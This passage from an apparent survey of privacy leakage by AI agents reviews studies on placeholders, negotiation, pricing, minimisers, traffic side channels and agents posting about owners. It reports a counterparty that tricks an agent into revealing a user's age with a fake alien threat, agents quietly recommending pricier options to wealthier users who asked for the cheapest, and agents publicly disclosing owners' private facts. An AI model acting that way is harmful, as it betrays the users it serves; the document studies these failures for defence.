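Yang and Iqbal tested this on 2,182 real prompts, using GPT-4.1 both as the chatbot and as an operator trying to build an advertising profile. They scored privacy from 0 to 1 by how much the profile differed from the one the original prompt would have produced. The program raised the privacy score from 0.21 to 0.78 but lowered the score for the answers' usefulness from 0.90 to 0.75. About 74% of prompts did well on both measures. For another 17.5%, the answer was useful but the operator could still build much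 of the profile. The program needs a 12-billion-parameter language model on the user's computer, which takes up about 9 gigabytes of graphics memory.

The privacy score probably overstates the protection. The program chose decoys for 85% of the sensitive parts, and a decoy leaves the true request in the prompt. If the operator thought two dietary requirements equally likely to be the real one, 1 bit of uncertainty would remain, so a single decoy would reduce leakage from 3 bits to 2. But the score averages the profile labels linked to each true label, so it can rise even when the true label is still in the profile. Yang and Iqbal also do not consider operators that try to undo the disguise by comparing a user's prompts over time.

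### Sending placeholders instead of facts

*PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent between the user's device and the cloud. Suppose a user wants to know how much money will be left after paying the rent. A small model on the device replaces the bank balance and the rent with the labels BALANCE and RENT. The large model in the cloud plans to subtract RENT from BALANCE, and the device does the calculation with the real figures. The device then summarises the result, masks any new private details and sends the summary to the cloud so that the large model can plan the next step.

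Yuan and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. They measured how many tasks it completed correctly and what share of the private details still reached the cloud. For comparison, they also tested a single cloud agent with a conventional filter that masks details by matching patterns.

| System | Airline: correct | Airline: leaked | Shop: correct | Shop: leaked |
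|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAAC, no masking | 84.7% | not measured | 89.8% | not measured |
| PAAC, masking names, emails, dates and similar | 64.7% | 5.6% | 69.3% | 5.6% |
| PAAC, also masking open-ended details such as products | 64.0% | 15.7% | 58.5% | 16.2% |
| Conventional filter, strictest setting | 66.7% | 49.9% | 28.4% | 51.5% |

PAAC leaked much less than the filter and was also far more accurate on the shop's tasks. But masking lowered its accuracy by 20 to 31 percentage points compared with sending everything. Yuan and colleagues ran the device's model on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so the tests don't show how fast the system would be on a phone.

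The cloud still receives the plan and the labels, which Yuan and colleagues deliberately exclude from what they protect. A label such as RENAL_DIET would reveal the secret by itself. A vaguer label such as DIET hides more, but then the cloud model can't use its knowledge of kidney disease to choose a dish. Yuan and colleagues report a similar limitation in travel planning, where the cloud model can't use its knowledge of a place whose name is hidden, and needs search tools or maps instead.

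Placeholders therefore work best for details whose meaning the model does not need, such as account numbers. A preference is harder to mask because the right choice depends on its meaning. To hide the preference from the cloud completely, the device has to make that choice itself.

### When the agent uses what it knows against its user

Even if nobody else can read a user's data, the agent can use it in ways the user didn't want. *Et Tu, Brute?* reports experiments in which agents could look up a user's profile or read their email before recommending flights, health insurance or graduate programmes. The 32 synthetic users differed in finances, jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods, but made identical requests and had the same 200 options.

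Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. When users said only something neutral, such as that they had a meeting in Chicago, this wasn't necessarily a mistake, since richer people may prefer a more comfortable flight. It was harder to defend when users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations then averaged $208 more for wealthy users than for poorer ones ($336 versus $128). The gap was about $20 for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything other than price.

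Sealed servers, shuffled reports and private retrieval would not have prevented this, because the agent itself was using the information. Limiting what the agent could read helped, but only when the limit covered the right facts. Blocking access to financial details reduced the flight gaps from $92–$198 to $17 or less. Blocking employment details increased GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, apparently because the model relied more on the financial details it could still see. Hiding the structured profile wasn't enough, since agents could work out a user's wealth from their email.

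A clear instruction worked better than a general one. When users gave a maximum price as a number, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiments used single requests and did not test long-term memory or instructions against profiling.

An auditor can run the same kind of test by giving an agent the same request several times, changing only the user's apparent income, and comparing the results. If the user asked for the cheapest flight, the recommendation should stay the same.

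## Checking what sellers and other counterparties see

A counterparty is the person, firm or agent on the other side of a transaction, and it has to learn something for the transaction to take place. The restaurant, unlike the operator, has to know which dish the user needs. This holds even if the agent runs on the user's own device, because the restaurant must still receive an order it can read.

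Counterparties can also profit from what they learn. A seller who knows the most a customer would pay can charge that much, so a user whose agent leaks information can lose money as well as privacy. An auditor therefore has to separate what the agent must reveal to make the deal from what else it reveals through its manner.

### What a deal has to reveal

Suppose an agent is shopping for a bicycle. The most its user would pay is one of eight budgets, $100, $200 and so on up to $800, and the seller considers them equally likely. The seller posts a fixed price of $500. The agent buys if the budget is at least $500 and declines otherwise. Either way, the seller can rule out four of the eight budgets, so it learns 1 bit. An agent that revealed less would sometimes overspend or miss a purchase its user wanted, so of the three verdicts, "binding trade-off" applies here.

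How much the seller learns about a user's budget depends on the price. At $200, seven in eight users buy, and the seller learns only 0.54 bits on average. A sale reveals 0.19 bits, but a refusal reveals that the budget is exactly $100.

If the seller is willing to bargain, the agent opens at $100 and raises its offer by $100 after each refusal until it reaches its limit. A seller who refuses every offer until the agent stops learns the exact budget, which is 3 bits of information. If the seller instead accepts any offer of $500, users with budgets of $500 or more look alike, while those with less reveal their exact budgets without getting the bicycle. The seller then learns 2 bits on average, twice what the posted price required.

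It also matters when the seller learns about the user's budget. With a posted price, the seller learns too late to change what this user pays. If they bargain, the seller learns while it can still change the price, and a patient seller can get $800 from a user who would have paid $500 at the posted price.

Secure computation could compare the buyer's budget with the lowest price the seller would accept and tell both sides only whether a deal is possible. They would still have to agree on a price. If they chose the midpoint, the seller could work out the budget from the price and its own minimum. Setting the price at the seller's minimum avoids this but gives the seller a reason to overstate that minimum. Even if the agent buys nothing, saying whether it would accept particular prices can reveal the budget, since three well-chosen prices are enough to identify one budget among eight.

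### What an agent's shopping style reveals

Shopping agents often talk with sellers before they buy. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested how much these conversations reveal. They ran 720 dialogues between an AI agent shopping for wireless headphones and another selling them. The shop had five headphone models, priced from $49.99 to $399.99. The seller's agent could offer up to 10% off if asked, and was told not to bring up budget.

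In half the dialogues, the buyer's agent had one of six budgets between $50 and $500, with strict instructions to keep it confidential and to steer any question about it back to features. In the other half, the agent had only a description of its user, such as a graduate student on a very tight budget or an audiophile with an expensive home system. Alavi and Nozari wrote six descriptions, each meant to suggest one of the six budgets. A third AI agent then read each dialogue, without the shop's price list, and estimated the most the user would pay.

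The slope in this table is how many dollars the estimate rises for each extra dollar of target budget. A slope of 1 means the estimates fully track the budget, and a slope of 0 means they don't respond to it.

| What the buyer's agent had | What the third agent read | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the user | The whole dialogue | 1.00 | $48 |
| A description of the user | The dialogue without persona cues | 0.93 | $50 |
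| A description without financial words | The whole dialogue | 0.85 | $58 |
| A confidential budget | The whole dialogue | 0.21 | $92 |

With descriptions, the average estimates ranged from $88 for the student to $510 for the audiophile. With confidential budgets, they ranged only from $111 to $222. Alavi and Nozari attribute this to role coherence, meaning an agent representing a particular kind of person shops as that person would. The student's agent asked whether better noise cancellation was worth another $40, while the audiophile's asked about lossless sound.

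Another AI agent removed persona cues from the dialogues by deleting references to the users' jobs, possessions, habits and finances. It missed some, since one edited opening still asked for something "reasonably priced". But removing all financial words from the descriptions before the shopping began still left a slope of 0.85, so those words account for only part of the effect.

Only 58% of the estimates fell within 25% of the target when the agents had full descriptions. When Alavi and Nozari deleted all dollar amounts from the dialogues, the average estimates still ranked the six users correctly, but the audiophile's was $1,390 instead of $500. Deleting the amounts offers users little protection, because a real seller knows its own prices.

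Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part in the study, so the results may not hold for other models. A bigger limitation is that the described users were invented and had no budgets. The $500 figure was the budget Alavi and Nozari had in mind when they described the audiophile, and it was guessed by a copy of the model that did the shopping. Three descriptions written for the same $300 target produced average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. The budgets of real consultants and students vary much more than that. By the data-processing inequality, if an agent has only a description, its conversation can reveal no more about the user's real budget than the description does. The study therefore shows that agents pass on much of what a description suggests about money, but it does not show how accurate those suggestions are for real people.

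Alavi and Nozari conclude that no change to an agent's instructions can close this channel. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because only the agents with budgets were told to be discreet, so they differed from the agents with descriptions in more than one way. An obvious test would be to tell an agent with a description to ask for the specifications and price of every model, then choose one without further discussion. The seller would learn which model it had sold but couldn't distinguish between users who bought the same one, even if some would have paid much more.

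They propose three defences but test none of them. One is an intermediary that replaces the description with a generic request, such as "comfortable headphones with strong noise cancellation", and passes only that to the shopping agent. This seems the most promising, because the agent can't act on a description it never received. However, the request has to leave out more than references to money, and the user may get a worse match if it omits something important.

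Another defence is for the agent to present a different persona in each session. This would make a seller's long-term profile of the user less accurate, but the seller could still set its price to suit each persona. A student whose agent posed as an audiophile might get higher prices and unsuitable advice. The last defence is to pool many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a person. This limits what sellers can keep on file, but a seller can still raise the price during a conversation without knowing the buyer's name.

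### Private facts the counterparty didn't need

In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence of excess leakage. They built thousands of tasks in which an agent bargains, pursues a complaint or applies for something on a user's behalf. Each task includes private facts that would help the other side and that the agent doesn't need to disclose. After the agent replies, a second model plays the counterparty and lists the private facts it can infer. A third model scores the leakage from 0% to 100%, giving more weight to more damaging facts.

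Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11%, GPT-5.5 19% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B 37%. In a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget and lease constraints.

Huang and colleagues then trained Llama, rewarding it for progress on the task and penalising it for anything the simulated counterparty could infer. Its leakage fell to 6% while its task score rose from 58% to 63%, so the task had not required most of its original leakage. Instructions alone were less reliable. A prompt about loyalty reduced Llama's leakage to 19% but slightly raised Claude Opus 4.8's.

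Most of the trained models' remaining leaks came from saying too much, such as supporting a reasonable request with a fact nobody had asked for. The tests scored single replies, so they don't show how much an agent would reveal over a long negotiation.

### Adding noise to the bargaining

An agent can reveal its limit through its offers even if it volunteers no information. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of an agent bargaining over health insurance that offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking increases correctly suggest that its budget is about $3,000.

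Rani's defence is to add random noise to the offers. Before the noise, the offer in round t of a negotiation with at most T rounds is

offer = opening offer + (budget − opening offer) × (t/T)^α

where α controls how quickly the agent gives ground. The typical size of the noise is a maximum value multiplied by (1 − t/T)^β, so it shrinks as the negotiation goes on, and β controls how fast. If the noise pushes an offer above the budget, the agent lowers the offer to the budget.

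Rani tested this on 3,000 simulated negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. Three machine-learning attackers tried to guess each budget from the offers, and a guess counted as correct if it was within $300, or 5% of the full range. They were right 82–83% of the time without noise and 33–40% of the time with it. Adding noise also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in agreement from 97.0% to 90.4%, and reaching agreement took about 43% longer.

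The accuracy figures look good, but the design has a weakness in the last round. In that round t equals T, so the offer equals the budget and the added noise is zero. An observer who sees the offer knows the budget exactly, so no finite epsilon can describe the protection.

Rani recognises this problem and sets a minimum noise level of 0.05 in the experiments, which have three rounds. This equals the error allowed in a correct guess, if both use the same 0-to-1 scale, as they appear to. Suppose an observer guesses that the budget equals the last offer. Half the time, the noise is positive, so the agent lowers the offer to exactly the budget and the guess is exact. Otherwise, the offer is too low, but by less than 0.05 in about 68% of cases. The observer is therefore right in about 84% of negotiations that reach the last round, which matches the trained attackers' accuracy without noise.

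The formal guarantee is also weak. Under Rani's formula, the last round alone has an epsilon of 20, which allows an offer to be almost 500 million times as likely under one budget as under another. Rani acknowledges that the total epsilon may be large. The proof assumes that the agent caps its offers at a public figure, but in the experiments the agent capped them at the private budget.

The three attackers probably did much worse than this simple rule because they had trained only on negotiations without noise. They may have failed because the new offers were unfamiliar rather than because the offers hid the budget. Rani therefore also tested a neural network that adapted to the noise. Its accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 32.5% for the ordinary network. However, one of the attackers that hadn't adapted did better, at 40.2%, and the paper gives little detail about how the network adapted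 or how much noisy data it was given. An attacker that understood the method should do at least as well as someone who reads the last offer, so this test doesn't show that the defence would work against a well-informed seller.

The effect on the user's finances is also less favourable than it appears. Rani measures deal quality by the agreed price as a share of the budget, and reports a rise from 0.890 to 0.908 as a small improvement. But this rise means the buyer pays more, by $54 on a budget of $3,000.

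Noise in the early rounds can't hide a limit that the agent later offers. A safer agent would stop before reaching the limit. If the bicycle buyer never offered more than $500, all users with budgets of $500 or more would look the same to the seller, but those with larger budgets would lose any deal that needed a higher offer.

### Whether the other side can use what it learns

Current agents may be poor at exploiting what they know about each other. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), AI agents negotiated the price, warranty, delivery date and seven other terms of a car purchase. In some trials, an agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the list and took it into account early on.

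Knowing the other side's priorities did little to help the agents. The researchers scored each result from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for the agent's ideal deal. When only the seller's agent knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's average score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, though the seller's fall is small enough that it could be due to chance. The sellers' agents tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting much in return. Making both agents pair every concession with a demand didn't lead to more efficient deals. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

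A user shouldn't rely on this weakness. The main tests used Qwen3-235B, with a repeat on DeepSeek-R1, and both models date from 2025. The lists also ranked preferences but didn't include a budget. Using a ranked list takes skilful trading across several terms, but a seller with a good estimate of the user's budget can charge more with an ordinary pricing program.

### When hiding a preference pays

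In the bicycle example, if we ignore the seller's costs, the most profitable single price is $400 or $500, which earns an average of $250 per visitor. A seller who knew every user's budget could charge each user that amount and earn an average of $450 per visitor. All eight users would then get a bicycle, instead of four at a price of $500, but none would pay less than their budget.

Real personalised prices are less extreme. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field study by Dubé and Misra, who estimated that personalised prices raised profit by 19% over the best single price and reduced consumers' total gain by 23%. More than 60% of consumers nevertheless paid less.

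Sellers can learn what people will pay from their past purchases. *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (Acquisti and Varian, 2001) analyses a seller who meets each customer twice. Suppose half the customers value each purchase at $800 and half at $300. Over the two visits, a fixed price of $800 earns an average of $800 per customer, and a fixed price of $300 earns $600. If customers don't think ahead, the seller can earn $950 by charging everyone $800 the first time, then offering $300 to those who refused and charging the rest $800 again.

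But customers who understand the scheme will refuse the first offer and wait for the lower price. To persuade the high-value customers to buy twice, the seller can charge them at most $1,100 in total, which reduces its average revenue to $700. It would do better with a fixed price. Acquisti and Varian prove that this holds for any two valuations if all customers think ahead and can hide their purchase history, and the seller commits to its pricing policy in advance. An agent could do the waiting and hiding for its user.

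The result changes when recognised customers get better service. Acquisti and Varian show that personalised prices can be profitable if returning customers get a service that high-value customers appreciate more than others do, such as one-click ordering or useful recommendations. Customers who hide their history then lose that service.

*Online Privacy and Information Disclosure by Consumers* (Ichihashi, 2019) studies this choice between good recommendations and low prices. In a simple example, a shop sells two jackets and recommends one. Each jacket independently has a 40% chance of being worth $200 to the user and is otherwise worth $100. The user can let the shop work out which jacket suits them better, or keep that information private.

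If the user keeps the information private, there is a 40% chance that the recommended jacket is worth $200 to them. The shop would earn an average of $80 by charging $200, so it charges $100 and always makes a sale. If the user shares the information, the chance rises to 64%, and charging $200 would earn an average of $128.

| What happens | Price | User's average gain | Shop's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
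| The user hides their tastes, then the shop sets a price | $100 | $40 | $100 |
| The user reveals their tastes, then the shop sets a price | $200 | $0 | $128 |
| The shop has already fixed a price of $100, then the user reveals their tastes | $100 | $64 | $100 |
| The shop fixes its price first, expecting users to reveal their tastes | $200 | $0 | $128 |

An agent should therefore hide its user's favourite while the seller can still change the price, and reveal it once the price is fixed. This works for one user, but if every agent does the same, sellers will expect it and set higher prices from the start. Ichihashi proves, under fairly general conditions, that sellers gain by promising not to use personal information for pricing, while consumers lose. A seller that makes this promise can still charge everyone more because its recommendations have improved. Ichihashi compares the promise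 to the no-haggle policies of some car makers, which let customers describe what they want without weakening their bargaining position.

Revealing something about a budget sometimes helps the user. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (2019) shows that consumers can gain by proving that they belong to a group with lower valuations. Suppose the bicycle costs $500, and users with budgets of $300 or $400 can prove that their budget is one of those two amounts without saying which. The seller's most profitable price for this group is $300. Both users can now buy a bicycle they couldn't afford at $500. The one with $400 pays $100 less than their limit, and nobody else pays more. This requires proof that users with larger budgets can't fake. The group must also include different budgets, because a user who proves an exact budget will pay all of it.

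Secrecy can also prevent deals that both sides would want. In Xie's model, a seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a share of the product's value, and the buyer's agent requires a minimum share. If both shares are 20% and the seller's agent estimates that the product is worth $500 to the buyer, it asks for $400. If the buyer's agent estimates $450, it will pay at most $360. The deal fails even though both sides accept the same split.

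Xie suggests that a protocol could calculate how far a price exceeds the buyer's limit without disclosing the limit. But a seller who learned the exact excess could subtract it from the price to find the limit, so the protocol should reveal to the seller only whether the price is too high.

Banning disclosure of individual budgets may not prevent personalised prices either. *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare* (2026) shows that sellers can combine permitted information with what other buyers tell them. Suppose two customers are each equally likely to have a high or a low budget, and the seller learns only whether their budgets match. This reveals nothing about either customer separately, but once one states a budget, the seller knows the other's too. A rule that limits only what a disclosure reveals about each customer separately would allow this, and the problem grows when sellers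 deal with the same people repeatedly or share data.

### Intermediaries that limit what the agent knows

An agent can't tell a counterparty something it doesn't know. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, use this principle to protect users from counterparties that try to trick an agent into disclosing personal data. Their design uses two language models:

1. The user describes the task, such as booking a table at a restaurant.
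2. The first model, called the minimiser, reads the user's whole profile and selects only the details that the task needs. It has no contact with the restaurant.
3. The second model talks to the restaurant and can see only those details.
4. If the restaurant asks for something else, the second model has to ask the user.

The researchers tested the design with invented users whose profiles had 26 entries, including age, medication and religion. In one attack, a restaurant said that aliens had invaded and would attack the Earth unless the agent revealed its user's age. When a single Gemini Ultra model held the whole profile, it protected 94% of private details without an attack, but only 45% under attacks of this kind. With the minimiser, the agent protected 97% even under attack. However, the minimiser sometimes withheld details the task needed, so the share of appropriate questions the agent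 answered correctly without an attack fell from 99% to 89%.

These were 2024 models, so the exact figures are out of date, but the reasoning behind the design still holds. The counterparty can't influence the minimiser, and tricking the second model reveals only what the minimiser has passed on. However, the minimiser needs a specific task description. When it was given only the general area, such as "recommendations", average protection fell from 97% to 69%, even without an attack.

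*ToolMinimize* (2026) applies the same principle later in the process. It checks each request that an agent is about to send to an outside service and removes data the service doesn't need. One user instruction can lead to 5 to 20 such requests. The tool works best when a service's documentation specifies the minimum data the service needs. Otherwise, it relies on which fields the service marks as required, so a service can get more data by marking more fields as required.

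The minimiser still reads the full profile, so the user has to trust it and whoever runs it. Lin and colleagues classify AirGapAgent as a defence supported by test results, with no differential privacy guarantee.

Both tools control which facts reach the counterparty, but not what it can infer from the agent's choices. For the headphone shopper, a minimiser could replace the description of the student with a list of required features, much like the intermediary Alavi and Nozari propose. It could also keep the budget in a separate program that approves or rejects a single final price, so the agent talking to the seller has no budget to reveal. For the restaurant order, it could remove the diagnosis, the user's age and the reason for the request, but it would have to keep the name of the dish, which alone reveals the requirement.

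## Checking what network carriers and the public see

A restaurant has to read an order to cook it. The network carrier only has to transmit the order, and strangers who come across the agent online have no part in the transaction.

Carriers include the user's internet provider, an employer's network, a café's Wi-Fi and any VPN company that relays the user's traffic. Encryption stops them from reading messages, but they can usually see which site a device contacts, when, and how much data passes. If the dinner agent consults a kidney charity's website before ordering, the site's name may reveal the diagnosis even though the carriers can't read the order.

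### What a research agent's visits reveal

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that answer a question by searching the web and writing a report. When these agents run on the user's own computer, the question is kept from an AI company, but every web request goes through the user's own connection. The agents typically contact 70 to 140 sites per question, which leaves a much denser trail than a person's browsing.

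The observer in the study sees the names of the sites, the order and timing of the visits, and the amount of data. It can't see the pages, the search terms or the question. An AI model guessed each question from the list of sites, and another model scored each guess from 0 to 1. In the main test of 20 questions, the guesses scored 0.77 for the purpose of the question, 0.735 for the kind of source it called for and 0.52 for its specific subject.

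Jeong and colleagues summarise this as recovering over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in the prompts. That figure measures similarity, not the share of questions the observer worked out. In their example, someone asks to compare Italy's and Spain's visas for remote workers, and the observer guesses a question about work visas in southern Europe. They count this as a success because both questions would send an agent to similar sites. On another set of questions, the first two scores were only 0.585 and 0.615.

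The researchers also invented users with 32 recorded traits each and gave the agent questions that reflected some of those traits. After seven sessions, the observer's guesses scored above 0.7 on 12 to 14 traits for most users, and on 19 for some. The scores were highest for health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90). But where most people have insurance and few are veterans, an observer could score well on both without seeing any traffic, so these two scores don't show how much the traffic helped.

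The results also depend on the user taking few precautions. Jeong and colleagues assume that the device looks up site names without encryption, that the observer sees the whole session, and that the user doesn't use a VPN or Tor, a network that hides where traffic is going by passing it through several relays.

### Visiting fewer sites

Large hosting networks sometimes hide which site a device is contacting, so the researchers tested observers who see only some of the visits. The last column of this table is an AI model's rating of the agent's report when the report draws on the same share of sites.

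| Share of sites | Score for purpose | Score for kind of source | Quality of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.770 | 0.735 | 8.55 |
| 40% | 0.765 | 0.700 | 8.50 |
| 20% | 0.725 | 0.695 | 8.60 |
| 10% | 0.610 | 0.555 | 8.54 |
| 5% | 0.530 | 0.455 | 8.32 |
| 2% | 0.345 | 0.410 | 7.65 |

Hiding a few visits barely helps, because an observer who sees only one site in five guesses almost as well as one who sees them all. But the agent could skip nine sites in ten and write an equally good report. Most of its visits therefore expose the user without improving the report, which is excess leakage.

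Jeong and colleagues also tested decoys, which are invented questions that the agent researches alongside the real one. With five decoys, the attack's scores fell by an average of 29% across six measures. The user gets only the real report, so its quality doesn't suffer, but the agent researches six questions to answer one. Having the agent visit only a tenth of the sites lowered the same scores by an average of 27% and saves work.

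Decoys were less effective at hiding traits. They reduced the median score by 24% for work-related traits and 8% for demographic traits, but did not change it for behavioural traits. Shuffling all the visits together made the questions easier to guess than using decoys alone, although the researchers had expected it to strengthen the defence.

They conclude that only network-level protection such as a VPN is robust. A VPN sends all traffic through an encrypted tunnel, so the internet provider sees a connection to the VPN company but not the sites the agent visits. The VPN company can see those sites, though, and Jeong and colleagues list VPN providers among the possible observers. Running an agent at home therefore keeps the question from the operator, but someone else may still be able to see which sites the agent visits.

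### Recognising a browsing style

Hiding the names of the sites doesn't hide the sizes, directions and timings of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. In *PersonaFingerprint*, Song, Wang and Martin (2026) tested whether an observer could use these to recognise a type of user. AI agents browsed ten websites, including Amazon, YouTube and LinkedIn, in the manner of 15 invented characters, such as an impatient skimmer and an academic who read everything closely.

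With traffic from all ten sites mixed together, a classifier given 1,000 packets at a time picked the right character about 84% of the time. It chose from 15 characters and "none of these", so random guessing would have been right about 6% of the time. With a tenth of the training data, it was right 55% of the time. It wrongly matched traffic from unfamiliar characters to one of the 15 about a third of the time, so an observer could also build a false profile of someone.

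These figures probably overstate the risk to real people, whose habits differ less than those of characters written to be distinct. Song and colleagues leave tests on larger datasets with real users to future work. They also took each set of 1,000 packets from a single connection. A VPN company could separate a user's connections, but someone watching the tunnel from outside would see them mixed together.

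The classifier recognised browsing styles that the agents had instructions to imitate. A shopping agent doesn't need to scroll at its user's pace or linger over reviews its user would enjoy. It could fetch pages on the same schedule for everyone and still choose the right product. Much of this leakage therefore looks unnecessary for personalisation, though the paper doesn't test any defences.

### Replies that arrive a few words at a time

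A carrier can also learn from the traffic between a user and an AI company. Chatbots usually send a reply in pieces as they generate it, and encryption hides the text of each piece but not its length. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the pattern of lengths and delays reveals a conversation's topic. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained detectors to distinguish the two groups by their traffic.

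McDonald and Bar Or scored the detectors on a scale that reaches 100% when a detector finds every target conversation with no false alarms. For 17 of the 28 models, the best detector scored above 97%. They then projected the results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. They estimated that, for the same 17 models, a detector could find at least a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

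The test was too small to establish this. Even if a detector flagged none of the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true rate of false alarms could plausibly be as high as one in 4,000. On the projected network, that would mean two or three false alarms for every target conversation, and the detector might miss most of the target conversations. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's announcement of the research, also warns that the amount and variety of the test data limit these projections. The experiment does show that the traffic carries information about the topic, at least for one topic the observer chose in advance.

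The researchers tested three defences, and none removed the signal. The figures below are for GPT-4o mini, which they chose partly because the defences worked less well on it.

| Defence | Detector's score before | Detector's score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens (words or parts of words) at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

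Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models they tested. Fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic.

The 93% score comes from a test in which about half the conversations were on the target topic. Rare topics are much harder to detect, so the defence may work better in practice than it did in the test. In the earlier projection, a detector for the same model had a similar score, but about 98% of its alarms would have been false if it were set to catch a tenth of the target conversations. This helps to explain why Microsoft no longer considers the remaining risk on its Azure service a practical one.

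OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers had declined or not responded by November, when McDonald and Bar Or published their results. They had collected all of these results before the fixes. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack in practice. Cloudflare had already patched its own AI services against a related attack, which reconstructs the text of replies from token lengths.

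Anyone auditing an agent should ask whether it needs to send replies in pieces. People like to start reading at once, but an agent that orders dinner in the background can wait for the complete reply. If the company pads every reply to the same length and sends it after the same delay, the carrier sees the same thing for every user. The minimum leakage is then zero, so the verdict is excess leakage only. Complete protection uses more bandwidth and takes longer, but the agent can still order the right dish.

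### What agents post about their owners

The passer-by in the dinner example saw only a closed bag, but some agents publish what they write. Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026, is meant only for AI agents. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that can remember conversations with its owner and, with permission, read the owner's files.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, collected posts from Moltbook's first week. An owner claims an agent by posting a message on Twitter/X, and Moltbook then publicly links the agent to that account. The researchers used these links to match 10,659 agents to their owners, keeping only agents that had written posts and owners who had tweeted at least once besides the claim.

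A language model, Claude Haiku, checked each of the agents' 44,588 posts for personal information about the owner. The researchers excluded any category of information that already appeared in the agent's public biography and counted only posts that the model flagged with high confidence. By this count, 14.0% of posts and 34.6% of agents disclosed such information. In samples checked by hand, the researchers rejected 12.0% of the high-confidence findings and found disclosures in 1.7% of the posts where the model had found none. They also accepted 59% of the less confident findings, which the count excludes, so the true share of posts may be higher.

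Most of the disclosures were mild:

| What the agent disclosed | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Occupation | 27.3% |
| Location | 12.1% |
| Relationships | 6.1% |
| Habits and routines | 4.6% |
| Finances | 4.0% |
| Health | 1.0% |

In one typical post, an agent mentioned helping its owner with Android development. But in other posts, agents described an owner's severe haemophilia or said that courts had seized an owner's bank accounts.

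A disclosure is a leak only if it is true and the owner wanted to keep it private. Luo and colleagues consider several other explanations:

- **The owner wrote the post.** Some accounts may be people posing as agents. Excluding up to a fifth of the sample for suspicious posting times made little difference to the link between an agent's resemblance to its owner and its disclosures.
- **The owner wanted it shared.** Nearly half of the disclosing posts had a negative or mocking tone, which seems unlikely if owners had asked for them. But an owner might enjoy being mocked, or ask an agent to describe their troubles, and the researchers couldn't see the agents' private instructions.
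- **The information was already public elsewhere.** In three cases, the researchers read every tweet the owner had ever posted and found no mention of what the agent disclosed. The owners could still have shared it on other sites.
- **The agent made it up.** The researchers didn't check the disclosures against the owners' lives, and acknowledge that language models may have invented some of them.

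The 34.6% is therefore the share of agents that appeared to disclose something about their owners, and the share that revealed a real secret is unknown. The sample also consists of early adopters, many of them interested in cryptocurrency and software. Where the disclosures were real and unwanted, most were probably excess leakage, since an agent can discuss programming without naming its owner's illness.

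### Whether company makes agents less discreet

In a simulation, researchers can check whether a disclosure is true because they write the secrets themselves. For *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) built an imitation of Moltbook with 2,533 agents and 124 communities. Each agent had a private profile of an invented owner, with about 97 facts on subjects such as health, debts and work. Over 25 simulated days, the agents wrote about 111,000 posts and replies, and about 2% of these disclosed something from a profile.

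Of the replies that followed a disclosure, 12.8% contained one too, compared with only 1.6% of those that followed a reply without one. Priyanshu and colleagues call this contagion. Agents may well copy one another, but the thread's topic could also produce this pattern. More than 16% of items in the community for introductions contained disclosures, compared with under 2% in some technical communities. Two agents that introduce themselves in the same thread may both be answering the original invitation.

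In a second experiment, the researchers placed one agent at a time in a frozen copy of the network. Four of the five versions of this copy contained planted posts in which other agents casually shared details about their owners. The rate of privacy violations across the OpenAI models was 45.30%, compared with 19.95% on an existing benchmark of single prompts. This suggests that single-prompt tests can miss many privacy violations, as the tests of longer conversations with shared assistants also found. But the two figures come from different tasks, and the planted posts encouraged disclosure, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of being among other agents. The researchers used a small language model to judge the posts and advise treating their figures as an upper bound.

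Instructing agents to keep private information out of their posts reduced the number of posts that disclosed it from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o. Withholding the owner's profile from the agent would be more reliable. The agents could write about anything, and they did not need to know their owner's credit score for the experiment. Luo and colleagues suggest a less drastic fix, which is to keep private information in a separate part of the agent's memory that it can use for tasks but not for public posts.

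### When the visible behaviour is the service

Removing private facts doesn't help when the user wants the agent to express their own tastes in public. Suppose an agent runs a restaurant-review account in its user's voice. A vegan wants it to praise vegan cooking and a steak lover wants it to praise steak. No single set of reviews would satisfy both, so the user can't have personalised reviews without readers learning something about their tastes.

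The user presumably doesn't mind readers learning which food they like, but may object if the agent's imitation of their writing style also hints at their politics or religion.

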